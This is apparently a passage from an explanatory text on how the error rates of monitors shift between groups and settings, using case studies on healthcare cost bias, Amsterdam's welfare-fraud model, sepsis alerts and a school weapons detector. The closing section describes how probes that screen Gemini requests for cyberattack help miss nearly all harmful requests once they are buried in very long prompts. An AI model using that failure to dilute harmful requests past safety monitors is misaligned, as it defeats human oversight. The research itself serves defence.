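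The best-known example comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examined software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The software automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk. A missed threat here is a patient with serious health needs whom the software ranks too low to get help. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

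At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The software didn't use race as an input. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of conditions. Possible reasons include difficulty getting to a clinic, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Because less was spent on their care, Black patients had lower labels in the training data, and the software gave them lower scores than equally sick white patients. A Black patient could therefore fall below the cut-off while a healthier white patient was above it.

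The software's scores were well calibrated for cost, the label it was trained to predict. At the median score, Black patients later incurred costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995, so testing the software against that label would have found almost nothing wrong.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much the label mattered by training new models on the hospital's own data and changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The study's most quoted figure comes from a simulation, in which the Black share of patients automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation swapped patients according to the illnesses they turned out to have, information that no software could have had in advance, so the 26.7% is probably a better guide to what a new label can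 achieve.

Human review did little to help. Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black, compared with an expected 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with the same scores, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The vendor, Optum, told Undark that the study "grossly mischaracterized" a cost-prediction tool that one health system had used incorrectly. Obermeyer agreed that the tool predicted costs equally well for both groups but disputed that only one hospital was misusing it. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, Optum had itself confirmed the bias on data from more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost with health, which removed more than 80% of the bias by one measure.

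### Too few examples

Training usually minimises the total error over all cases, so a group with few cases has little influence on the result. Suppose a developer trains a school weapons scanner on 990 guns and 10 knives. A version that detects every gun but no knives still catches 99% of the weapons. If catching the knives would also cause more false alarms on umbrellas, training may well produce a version that misses the knives. Ten knives are also too few to cover the shapes and sizes that students might carry.

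Groups of people can also be under-represented in training data. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, in an essay reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, suggest that software that has trouble detecting Black faces was probably trained mostly on white ones. At Tufts, only 54 of the 1,049 hospitalisations with sepsis involved patients under 34. If the model's training data had a similar mix, about one in twenty of its sepsis cases came from that age group, and missing all of them would lower its overall sensitivity by only about five percentage points.

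### Records of where people looked

The previous section described selective labels, where the true answer is known only for cases that somebody checked. If people check some groups more than others, the training data will misrepresent how dangerous each group is.

Suppose a city has two districts of 1,000 people each, and 5% of the people in each district break a rule. Inspectors check 400 randomly chosen people in the north and find 20 offenders, then check 100 in the south and find 5. If the training data counts everyone else as compliant, the recorded rate is 2% in the north and 0.5% in the south. A model trained on this data will rate northerners as four times as risky as southerners. Its alarms send the inspectors back to the north, where they find more offenders, and the next round of data seems to confirm the model.

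Training the model only on people inspectors visited would solve the problem in this example because the visits were random, but real inspectors choose whom to visit. If they visit southerners only on strong suspicion, perhaps one in four of those visits will uncover an offence, and the model will learn that the south is the more dangerous district. The model can therefore be biased against either group, depending on how inspectors chose whom to visit and how developers treated the unchecked cases.

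The inputs can carry the same bias as the labels. Kusner and Loftus point out that a person's number of previous offences can reflect racial bias in policing, so removing race from the data doesn't remove its influence.

### Shortcuts that only work in the training data

A model may rely on any feature that helps it tell threats from harmless cases in training, even if the feature has nothing to do with the danger. Suppose a developer trains a scanner on staged walk-throughs in which hired testers carry guns and ordinary students carry laptops. The scanner would learn to treat a laptop as strong evidence that someone is harmless. In a real school, a student with a gun and a laptop would get a low threat score and walk through. The scanner would miss more weapons in schools that issue laptops than in schools that don't, even if the weapons were the same.

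The first Epic sepsis model had a similar problem because it relied on antibiotic orders. If doctors overlook infections more often in one group, the model will tend to miss cases in that group too.

Ordinary testing catches some of these problems. Splitting the results by group will reveal when a group had too few training examples, as long as the test data include enough people from that group. Bad proxies and one-sided records will still go undetected, since the test data usually come from the same source and contain the same mistake. Shortcuts also go undetected until somebody tests the monitor on data from elsewhere.

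### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

The developers of Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation in Amsterdam, tried hard to correct for biased data. Caseworkers had previously selected the applications. Investigators could ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

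Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model, Smart Check, on 3,400 past investigations. Its 15 inputs included an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out nationality, gender and age, and avoided obvious stand-ins for them such as postcodes. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that they still had to use labels from those investigations, which the city admitted depended on subjective judgement.

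Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and asked the city to run tests on the applicants' data. The first four rows below give the results for the first version of the model, with the share of wrong flags converted to a PPV. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
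| False-alarm rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| PPV | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| Miss rate | 56% | 41% |
| Base rate | 47% | 60% |

Whether this model is biased against non-Dutch applicants depends on the measure used. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, those who were non-Dutch were much more likely to be flagged than those who were Dutch. But flags on non-Dutch applicants were more often correct than flags on Dutch applicants.

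The city wanted to spread the burden of pointless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the second row, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. This does not necessarily equalise the false-alarm rates. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of both groups, the false-alarm rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones, because a smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants in this sample were harmless.

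By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The developers responded by giving less weight in the training data to non-Western applicants whose cases had merited investigation and more to those whose cases had not. They did the opposite for Western applicants. Suppose that 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western cases had merited investigation. In each group, multiplying the weight of the 60 cases with the more common outcome by 0.83 and that of the other 40 by 1.25 makes the cases that merited investigation count for about 50 out of 100. Using other inputs as stand-ins for nationality then no longer improves the model's predictions on the weighted data.

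In testing, the reweighting made the wrongly flagged shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal. But the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, grew wider. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had similarly warned that even if the reweighting made the model fairer to migrants overall, the model could still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in certain postcodes.

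The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. (Sources give start dates ranging from March to June.) The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that investigations increased, while the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed.

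According to a more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam, a platform for research about the city, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The accounts are hard to reconcile, partly because it is unclear what the model was compared with. Lighthouse Reports describes it as fully replacing the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which would mean the two were not compared at the same time, whereas the Pulitzer Center describes humans reviewing the same applications.

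"Inconclusive" seems a fair description of the result on bias. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged one man in ten. A 22% gap would then mean it wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. The same gap would be stronger evidence if the model wrongly flagged a higher share of applicants.

The reversal may also reflect how city staff judged the flags. The city had found that its caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the same pattern that later appeared in the pilot. In both cases, city staff decided which flags were wrong. If they cleared women and Dutch nationals more readily, both methods would appear biased against those groups. The published figures are not enough to test this explanation.

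The increase in investigations is easier to explain. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of benefit recipients. The model raised an alarm at scores above 0.56. If half the training cases but only 7% of real applications merit investigation, and the two sets are otherwise alike, a score of 0.56 means about a 9% chance that an application merits investigation. Lighthouse Reports likewise concludes that the threshold was too low and easy to raise. A higher threshold would not have settled the question of bias.

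In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. Some of the team wanted another year to refine it. The city put the cost at around 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 euros for the consultants Deloitte. It went back to using its caseworkers, though its own analysis had found that their errors were unequal too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that this was also a decision in favour of a biased process.

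### Why the error rates cannot all be equal

Amsterdam could not have equalised every row of the table even with perfect data. To see why, take a group of N cases with base rate p, and write FPR for its false-alarm rate and FNR for its miss rate. The group contains pN threats, so the monitor makes

pN × (1 − FNR) catches

and raises

(1 − p)N × FPR false alarms.

PPV is the share of alarms that are catches, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms for every catch. Multiplying the number of catches by this ratio gives the number of false alarms, and dividing both sides by (1 − p)N gives

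FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This is an arithmetic identity, so it holds for any monitor that catches at least one threat. For Dutch applicants in Amsterdam, it gives 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44, or about 26%, as in the table.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same miss rate but different base rates, the last two terms are equal and the first is not, so the false-alarm rates must differ. The only exception is a PPV of 100%, which means there are no false alarms. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this argument in 2017 in a study of software that predicts reoffending.

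Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan reached a similar result for the scores themselves, without any threshold. Suppose the scores are calibrated in each group, so that the average score in a group equals its base rate. Suppose also that threats have the same average score x in both groups, and harmless cases the same average score y. Then in each group

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

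which rearranges to (1 − p) × y = p × (1 − x). Two different values of p can both satisfy this only if y is 0 and x is 1. In other words, the monitor would have to give every threat a score of 100% and every harmless case a score of zero.

Mathematically, no model can achieve equality between groups on every measure at once, but a better model could narrow all the gaps together. This doesn't support Lighthouse Reports' claim that reducing one kind of bias will always increase another. In Amsterdam, however, the gap in positive predictive value (PPV) did grow when the city reweighted the data.

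The identity also treats the base rates as given. In Amsterdam they came from past investigations, so part of the difference between 47% and 60% may reflect whom caseworkers chose to investigate and how they judged them. Both figures are far above the 7% that caseworkers usually flagged, so these applicants were not a typical mix. If the true base rates are the same, it is mathematically possible for a city to equalise all three measures.

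### Sepsis alerts by age

The Tufts results are a cleaner test, because few people would doubt that older patients get sepsis more often.

| | Under 34 | 34 to 69 | Over 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitalisations | 7,647 | 16,485 | 7,808 |
| Base rate | 0.7% | 2.7% | 7.0% |
| Sensitivity | 35.2% | 58.9% | 67.1% |
| Specificity | 99.2% | 91.1% | 67.8% |
| PPV | 22.9% | 15.6% | 13.7% |
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

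The identity gives a false-alarm rate of 0.0070 × 3.37 × 0.352, or 0.8%, for the youngest group (under 34) and 0.075 × 6.30 × 0.671, or 32%, for the oldest. Both match the specificities in the table. If the oldest patients had the same PPV and miss rate as the youngest, their false-alarm rate would have to be about 9%, eleven times the youngest group's rate.

Some inequality was therefore unavoidable, but that doesn't explain why the errors took this form. One likely cause is that the researchers applied the same threshold to everyone. To see the effect of a single threshold, suppose every patient has either a 1% or a 20% risk of sepsis, and the monitor estimates each patient's risk correctly. It raises an alarm for those at 20%, who make up 2% of young patients and 30% of old ones.

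| Per 10,000 patients | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Catches | 40 | 600 |
| Misses | 98 | 70 |
| False alarms | 160 | 2,400 |
| Sensitivity | 29% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.6% | 26% |
| PPV | 20% | 20% |

The monitor misses most young patients with sepsis and raises false alarms for a quarter of healthy old patients, even though every score is correct and the same score means the same risk at any age. Most young patients who get sepsis come from the large low-risk group, for whom no alarm goes off.

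The real table resembles this one, which suggests that much of the gap at Tufts comes from using one threshold for groups with different risks. The threshold can't explain the whole gap, because the AUC, which doesn't depend on it, is clearly lower for patients over 69. This means the model was worse at telling which of them had sepsis. Chronic illness may be part of the reason, since it can produce abnormal readings that look like infection. Counting by each patient's highest score may also contribute, since older patients probably stay longer and so have more chances to get a high score.

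Biased or scarce training data could also contribute to the unequal errors, but the table can't show whether it did. Testing this would require comparing old and young patients with the same score to see whether they developed sepsis equally often. If the old patients developed it less often, the model overstated their risk. The PPVs suggest that it did, but they are averages over everyone above the threshold and can differ between groups even when every score is accurate.

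The model's false-alarm rate was 15.3% for white patients and 6.0% for Black patients, although Tuttle and colleagues describe its performance as similar across racial groups. The AUCs were close, at 0.84 for white patients and 0.89 for Black patients. The recorded base rates were 3.9% and 1.9%, and the identity implies that this difference alone would make the false-alarm rate roughly twice as high for white patients. But if clinicians were slower to suspect infection in Black patients, the study would have missed some of their sepsis, and the true base rates would be closer together.

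### Different thresholds for different groups

A hospital could respond to the age gap by lowering the alarm threshold for younger patients. At Tufts, the model missed 35 of the 54 young patients with sepsis and raised only about 64 false alarms in that age group over eleven weeks, so even doubling the false alarms would add fewer than one a day.

Separate thresholds are most justified when the scores are miscalibrated. If a score of 25 means a higher risk for a young patient than for an old one, a single threshold treats patients with the same risk differently, and separate thresholds would correct that. They also make sense if errors do more harm in one group than in another. A hospital might think that a missed case is worse in a patient with fifty years left to live, or that unnecessary antibiotics do more harm to a frail patient. The cost rule from the first section then gives each group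 its own threshold.

If scores are calibrated and each type of error does the same harm in every group, the same rule gives everyone the same threshold, and departing from it has serious drawbacks. In the invented example, raising the young patients' sensitivity from 29% to 90% would mean alarms on about 8,400 more of them, all at 1% risk, to catch 84 more cases. The hospital would be treating those patients as urgent while ignoring old patients with the same risk. It could also close the gap by raising the threshold for old patients, but the monitor would then miss the same large share of cases in both groups.

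Outside medicine, the objections are also legal and political. A system needs data on each applicant's nationality to apply different thresholds by nationality, and anti-discrimination law restricts this use of it. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a panel of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected to the model's use of year of birth as discriminatory, and the developers removed potentially discriminatory variables in response. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews such systems, advises against using characteristics such as gender to profile welfare recipients. A rule against using group membership may protect people from direct discrimination, but it also prevents developers from correcting unequal errors with group-specific thresholds.

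Small groups also make thresholds hard to tune. With only 54 septic patients under 34 at Tufts, the model's true sensitivity for that group could be anywhere from about a quarter to a half. A threshold tuned to those patients might work poorly for the next 54, and dividing the group further by sex or race, as de Zwart's objection would require, would leave only a handful of cases in each subgroup.

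## How changed operating conditions move the error rates

A hospital has to tune its monitor on past patients, and its future patients may be different. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases that developers used to build or test a monitor and the cases it now processes. It can happen over time, as when a new disease arrives, or between places, as when a second hospital buys a monitor that worked well in the first. Even if the software stays the same, the error rates can change because they also depend on the cases.

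### Four kinds of shift

A change in the mix of cases can change the error rates even if each kind of case stays the same. At Tufts, for example, the sepsis model raised far more false alarms for patients over 69 than for younger ones. Tuttle and colleagues' results imply that if the number of patients over 69 doubled, the overall false-alarm rate would rise from 12% to 16% and the sensitivity from 62% to 64%, although the model would handle a patient of any given age as before. The PPV would stay at about 14%, because the additional older patients would add true alarms as well as false ones.

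The base rate can also change while threats and harmless cases each look the same as before. The PPV then changes, but sensitivity and specificity don't, because they don't depend on how common threats are.

A more serious problem arises when the same readings come to imply a different risk, which machine learning researchers call concept drift. It can raise or lower every error rate. Moving a monitor between departments of one hospital can cause the same problem, as *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* illustrates. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables were statistically significantly associated with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Departments with fewer patients would produce fewer significant results, so sample size may explain part of the gap. White blood cell counts and C-reactive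 protein, both routine signs of infection, did not distinguish septic patients from others in some departments. Only lactate was a consistent sign in all nine. Simple scoring rules lost accuracy in departments where the variables they use were less informative, while machine learning models held up better.

Finally, the measurements can change while the patients stay the same. If a hospital bought thermometers that read half a degree too low, the effect would be like raising the threshold, with fewer false alarms and more misses. If the new thermometers were erratic instead, both error rates would probably get worse.

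The availability of blood counts also affects the error rate. Epic advises hospitals to ignore version 2's scores in the first hour of a visit if no blood count is available, because those scores vary so much. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, between 9.8% and 30.1% of septic patients, depending on the health system, met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. The study left them out. Counting them as misses would lower the model's sensitivity from 60% to 54% in the health system with the smallest share of these patients, and to 42% in the one with the largest. Some of the difference between systems probably comes from how quickly staff draw blood and laboratories return results.

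| What changes | Sensitivity and specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of cases | Move towards the rates of the group that grew | Can go either way |
| Base rate | Stay the same | Rises or falls with the base rate |
| Link between signs and danger | Can both move, usually for the worse | Usually falls |
| Sensors or records | Move in opposite directions if all scores drift one way, and both get worse if the readings get noisier | Can go either way |

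Most real changes alter several operating conditions at once. A hospital that opens a cancer ward gets a different mix of patients and probably more sepsis. It also gets patients whose abnormal blood counts may come from chemotherapy instead of infection.

### When threats become rarer

Suppose a sepsis monitor has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 94%, and the share of patients with sepsis falls from 3.5% to 1%.

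| Per 10,000 patients | Base rate 3.5% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Catches | 210 | 60 |
| Misses | 140 | 40 |
| False alarms | 579 | 594 |
| PPV | 27% | 9% |

The monitor hasn't changed, but a nurse who used to find sepsis behind about one alarm in four now finds it behind one in eleven. The nurse still has 654 alarms to check, down from 789, but these alarms catch less than a third as many cases, so the nurse could reasonably conclude that the software had broken.

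The risk scores also become too high. If threats and harmless cases each look as they did before, the correction is

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

Here the base rate falls from 3.5% to 1%, so the odds fall from 0.035/0.965 to 0.01/0.99, and the hospital should multiply the odds behind each score by about 0.28. A patient whom the monitor scores at 10% now has a real risk of about 3%. If the hospital thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it should still act at a real risk of 10%, which now corresponds to a score of about 28.5%. Raising the threshold to that score would lower the sensitivity, so the hospital should accept missing a larger share of a smaller number of threats.

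All of this assumes that the remaining threats are typical of the old ones. Suppose the original 350 septic patients consisted of 200 obvious cases, of which the monitor caught 90%, and 150 subtle ones, of which it caught 20%. It therefore caught 210 in total, or 60%. If better care outside the hospital prevented mostly obvious cases, leaving 20 obvious and 80 subtle ones, the monitor would catch only 34 of the 100, so its sensitivity would fall to 34% and its PPV to about 5%. Specificity can change for a similar reason, for example if a bad flu season fills the wards with feverish patients who don't have sepsis.

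### One sepsis model in four health systems

The first of those two examples is close to what happened at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in February 2026, followed version 2 of the Epic model through 227,091 encounters at Emory and three other health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU) and MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital that serves many poorer patients. Each system had tuned the model on its own past patients before switching it on. To compare the systems, the researchers set each one's threshold at the score that would have caught 60% of its septic patients.

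| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Septic patients who fell ill in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

OHSU has almost the same PPV as Emory, even though its false-alarm rate is twice as high, because its patients are nearly twice as likely to have sepsis. MetroHealth has a better PPV than Michigan despite having less than half the base rate, because an alarm at MetroHealth multiplies the odds of sepsis by about 15, compared with 3.5 at Michigan. If sepsis were as common at MetroHealth as at OHSU and its error rates stayed the same, about half of MetroHealth's alarms would be real.

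Base rates can't explain all the variation between hospitals. Sepsis was about as common at Tufts as at Emory (3.3%), and the model's sensitivity was similar, at 62%. But the false-alarm rate at Tufts was 12%, twice Emory's, and the PPV was 14.5%. Tufts hadn't tuned the model, which could account for some of the difference.

The four-system study suggests that the model is better at recognising sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that begins in the hospital. A patient who arrives with an infection looks very different from one with a broken wrist. Sepsis is harder to pick out when it begins in the second week after a transplant, because the patient was already very ill and so were the others on the ward. Michigan and OHSU, which are referral centres for complicated cases, had the lowest AUCs and the smallest shares of sepsis beginning in the emergency department.

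Longer stays don't appear to explain the gap. They produce more scores and so more chances of a false alarm, and a typical Michigan patient received 93 scores compared with 11 at MetroHealth, but the gap stayed just as wide when the researchers assessed each prediction separately. For sepsis within four hours, AUCs ranged from 0.75 at Michigan to 0.86 at Emory and MetroHealth, and staff would have to evaluate 69 alerts at Michigan to find one true case, compared with 24 at Emory.

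A study of the first Epic model found a similar pattern across more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The model was worse at predicting sepsis in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, and that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severe cases. But a lower base rate also lowers the PPV. At MetroHealth, better separation more than made up for this compared with Michigan, though it may not do so everywhere. With only nine hospitals, it would also be difficult to tell the effects of the three factors apart, since hospitals with many cancer patients tend to have more sepsis and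 more patients with several illnesses.

A monitor doesn't always perform worse in a new setting. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a sepsis model developed by Duke Health, on 205,005 encounters at the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.96 at all four sites. This is encouraging, although emergency departments are probably the easiest place to predict sepsis. A measure that, unlike the AUC, depends on the base rate (roughly the PPV averaged over all levels of sensitivity) varied more, from 0.18 to 0.25.

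### Why a threshold does not carry over

Michigan missed 40% of septic patients with a threshold of 14, and would have missed more with Emory's threshold of 37. Emory would have caught more cases with Michigan's threshold, but with more false alarms. Local tuning adjusts the model to each hospital's own patients, but it can't make septic patients equally easy to distinguish from other patients at every hospital.

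Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients, 40 of whom have sepsis, and both have perfectly calibrated monitors. At the first hospital, sepsis is fairly distinctive, and the monitor scores 60 patients at 40%, 24 of whom have sepsis. At the second, sepsis is less distinctive, and the monitor scores 160 patients at 15%, 24 of whom have sepsis. Everyone else at both hospitals scores about 2%. To catch 60% of the cases, the first hospital needs a threshold no higher than 40%, with 36 false alarms. The second needs a threshold no higher than 15%, with 136 false alarms. If the second hospital adopted a threshold of 37% from the first, its monitor would never raise an alarm.

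Copying another hospital's threshold doesn't copy its sensitivity or its number of alarms, even when the same threshold is right for both. Under the cost rule, two hospitals with calibrated scores and equal costs should use the same threshold, because the same score means the same risk. But a hospital that sets its monitor at 37 because another hospital caught 60% of its cases that way can't assume it will also catch 60%. The costs are seldom equal either, since each false alarm takes up a larger share of staff time on a ward with fewer nurses.

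The researchers also chose the study's thresholds in hindsight, since they knew which patients had developed sepsis when they looked for the score that caught 60% of them. A hospital has to choose its threshold in advance from older records, so its sensitivity would probably end up somewhat above or below the one it wanted.

### Sepsis alerts at the start of COVID-19

Conditions can change quickly within the same hospitals, as they did at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the first Epic model at 24 hospitals in four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They used a threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day. The table shows daily figures for selected weeks, with weeks counted from each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

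| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were gone, but this explains only part of the rise in the alert rate. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would have been a rate of 14%, while the actual rate was 21%.

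Judging by the weekly figures, the hospitals lost about a third of their patients in the first two weeks, while alerts rose only slightly. Over the next three weeks, the number of patients was nearly stable and alerts rose by another 44%. The second rise must have come mostly from sicker patients, or from patients with other illnesses that set off the sepsis alerts.

More sepsis alone probably can't explain why the share of patients flagged more than doubled in the 24 hospitals. In the 2021 Michigan study, the same model at the same threshold flagged 18% of all hospitalisations and 33% of those with sepsis. With those error rates fixed, the share flagged couldn't have doubled even if every patient had sepsis. The comparison is rough, because the Michigan figures are per stay and the 24-hospital figures are per day, but it suggests that the error rates changed as well as the base rate.

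Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers on both studies, gave two possible reasons for the extra alerts in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. COVID-19 patients were more critically ill than patients having planned surgery, and the sudden change in case mix may have made the model less accurate. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it doesn't show how many of the extra alerts were false. If they came from patients with severe infections and failing organs, many may have been correct by the usual definition of sepsis.

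Even correct alerts could have been less useful than before. Wong and colleagues point out that many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections, and antibiotics don't work against a virus. A miss did less harm if an alert would only have prompted the wrong treatment, and a false alarm did more harm because nurses had less time. Under the cost rule, both changes would justify a higher threshold even if the error rates had stayed the same.

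In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, Michigan paused its alerts altogether rather than raising the threshold. Nurses had reported a rise in alerts that Singh described as feeling "untenable". The pause stopped the false alarms, but it also stopped the correct alerts. The share of patients with alerts generally rose at the larger hospitals and varied at the smaller ones, so a single rule for all 24 hospitals would probably have worked badly at some of them.

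### The Wi-Fi weapons detector at Hempfield

Hospitals at least have years of records for tuning a monitor. A new kind of weapons detector starts with laboratory tests, and the first school to use it may be very different from the laboratory.

CurvePoint, a Pittsburgh company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a weapon detector called Wi-AI. Sensors near a school's doors measure how people and the things they carry reflect and distort Wi-Fi signals, and software looks for patterns it associates with a weapon. *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector* (Reese, 2025) reported that the company installed it at five doorways of Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania in December 2025. Chief executive Skip Smith said the detector had 95% accuracy and a 4% false-positive rate in laboratory tests. He gave the same figures in CBS News' *How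 AI technology could help Pittsburgh-area schools enhance security* and called them "great numbers".

The superintendent of another pilot district told Reese that a high school may have 1,000 students arriving within 20 to 25 minutes. Even if the detector worked as well at a school entrance as it had in the laboratory, a false-alarm rate of 4% would mean 40 false alarms in that time, or nearly two a minute.

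The Wi-AI detector at a Pennsylvania high school confused weapons with binders, metal water bottles and battery packs, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, which could have made Wi-AI its main security system. The superintendent, Mark Holtzman, said, "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much." Nearly everybody who walks into a school is unarmed, so accuracy there is almost the same as specificity. If Holtzman meant the share of people the detector classified correctly, the false-alarm rate was well above 5%. We can't tell from his remark how many guns the detector would miss.

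CBS News' *Hempfield Area School District delays rollout of AI weapon detection system* reports that the district had planned to introduce the system in late September 2026 but postponed it and kept its existing walk-through detectors. The district will receive a refund.

Smith replied that Hempfield had been a testing and evaluation site "rather than an operational deployment", and blamed "environmental challenges that affect reliability and consistency". The first point is fair, since a pilot is meant to find such problems before anyone relies on the system. Smith had also warned at the start that a real school might contain weapons or ways of hiding them that the software hadn't been trained on, though the trouble that came to light was with harmless objects. In his reply, he also said that CurvePoint was not currently supporting operational deployments anywhere, but in a press release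 that March, CurvePoint (2026) had announced a "new deployment agreement" with a different Pennsylvania district and claimed that the detector could support monitoring at crowded and obstructed doorways.

The two explanations for the failure point to different kinds of shift. Binders and battery packs suggest a changed mix of cases, with more confusing objects than the laboratory tests included. "Environmental challenges" suggests a problem with the sensor, because walls, doors and crowds also affect radio waves and differ between buildings. Both explanations could be true, and neither the company nor the school has published figures that would distinguish between them. More training data on water bottles would help at every school, but a detector that is sensitive to the building would need new testing at every door.

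Other detectors have had similar trouble when moved into schools. Pinellas County, Florida, tried a different system at two high schools and stopped after ten days because of false alarms and long queues, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Pinellas school leaders to give update on weapons detection system*. The problems were especially common at one of the schools.

### From short prompts to long ones

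The inputs to software that screens requests to a language model can change, and in particular they can get much longer. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested how well monitors for Google's Gemini models detect requests for help with cyberattacks when inputs are much longer.

Most of them were probes, small classifiers that read a language model's activations and estimate whether a request is harmful. Activations are the long list of numbers the model computes for each token (a word or part of a word) as it reads a text. A probe needs very little extra compute because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

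The researchers at Google DeepMind used short prompts to train most of the probes and to choose the thresholds. They then tested the probes on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit. They made these long prompts by combining short requests, some harmful and some harmless, with large amounts of ordinary code.

| Monitor | Misses, short | Misses, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
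|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe (weighted average) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, switched to highest scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Probe with short moving windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The averaging probe went from missing one attack in seven to missing nearly all of them, because the harmless tokens in a long prompt pull the average down. Suppose each token in a harmful passage scores +4, each harmless token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above zero. A 500-token harmful passage in a 1,000-token prompt gives an average of +1.5 and sets off the alarm. The same passage in a 900,000-token prompt gives an average of −0.997, almost the same as for a prompt with no harmful passage.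 The attention probe gives more weight to tokens that seem relevant, but 900,000 small weights can still outweigh a few hundred large ones.

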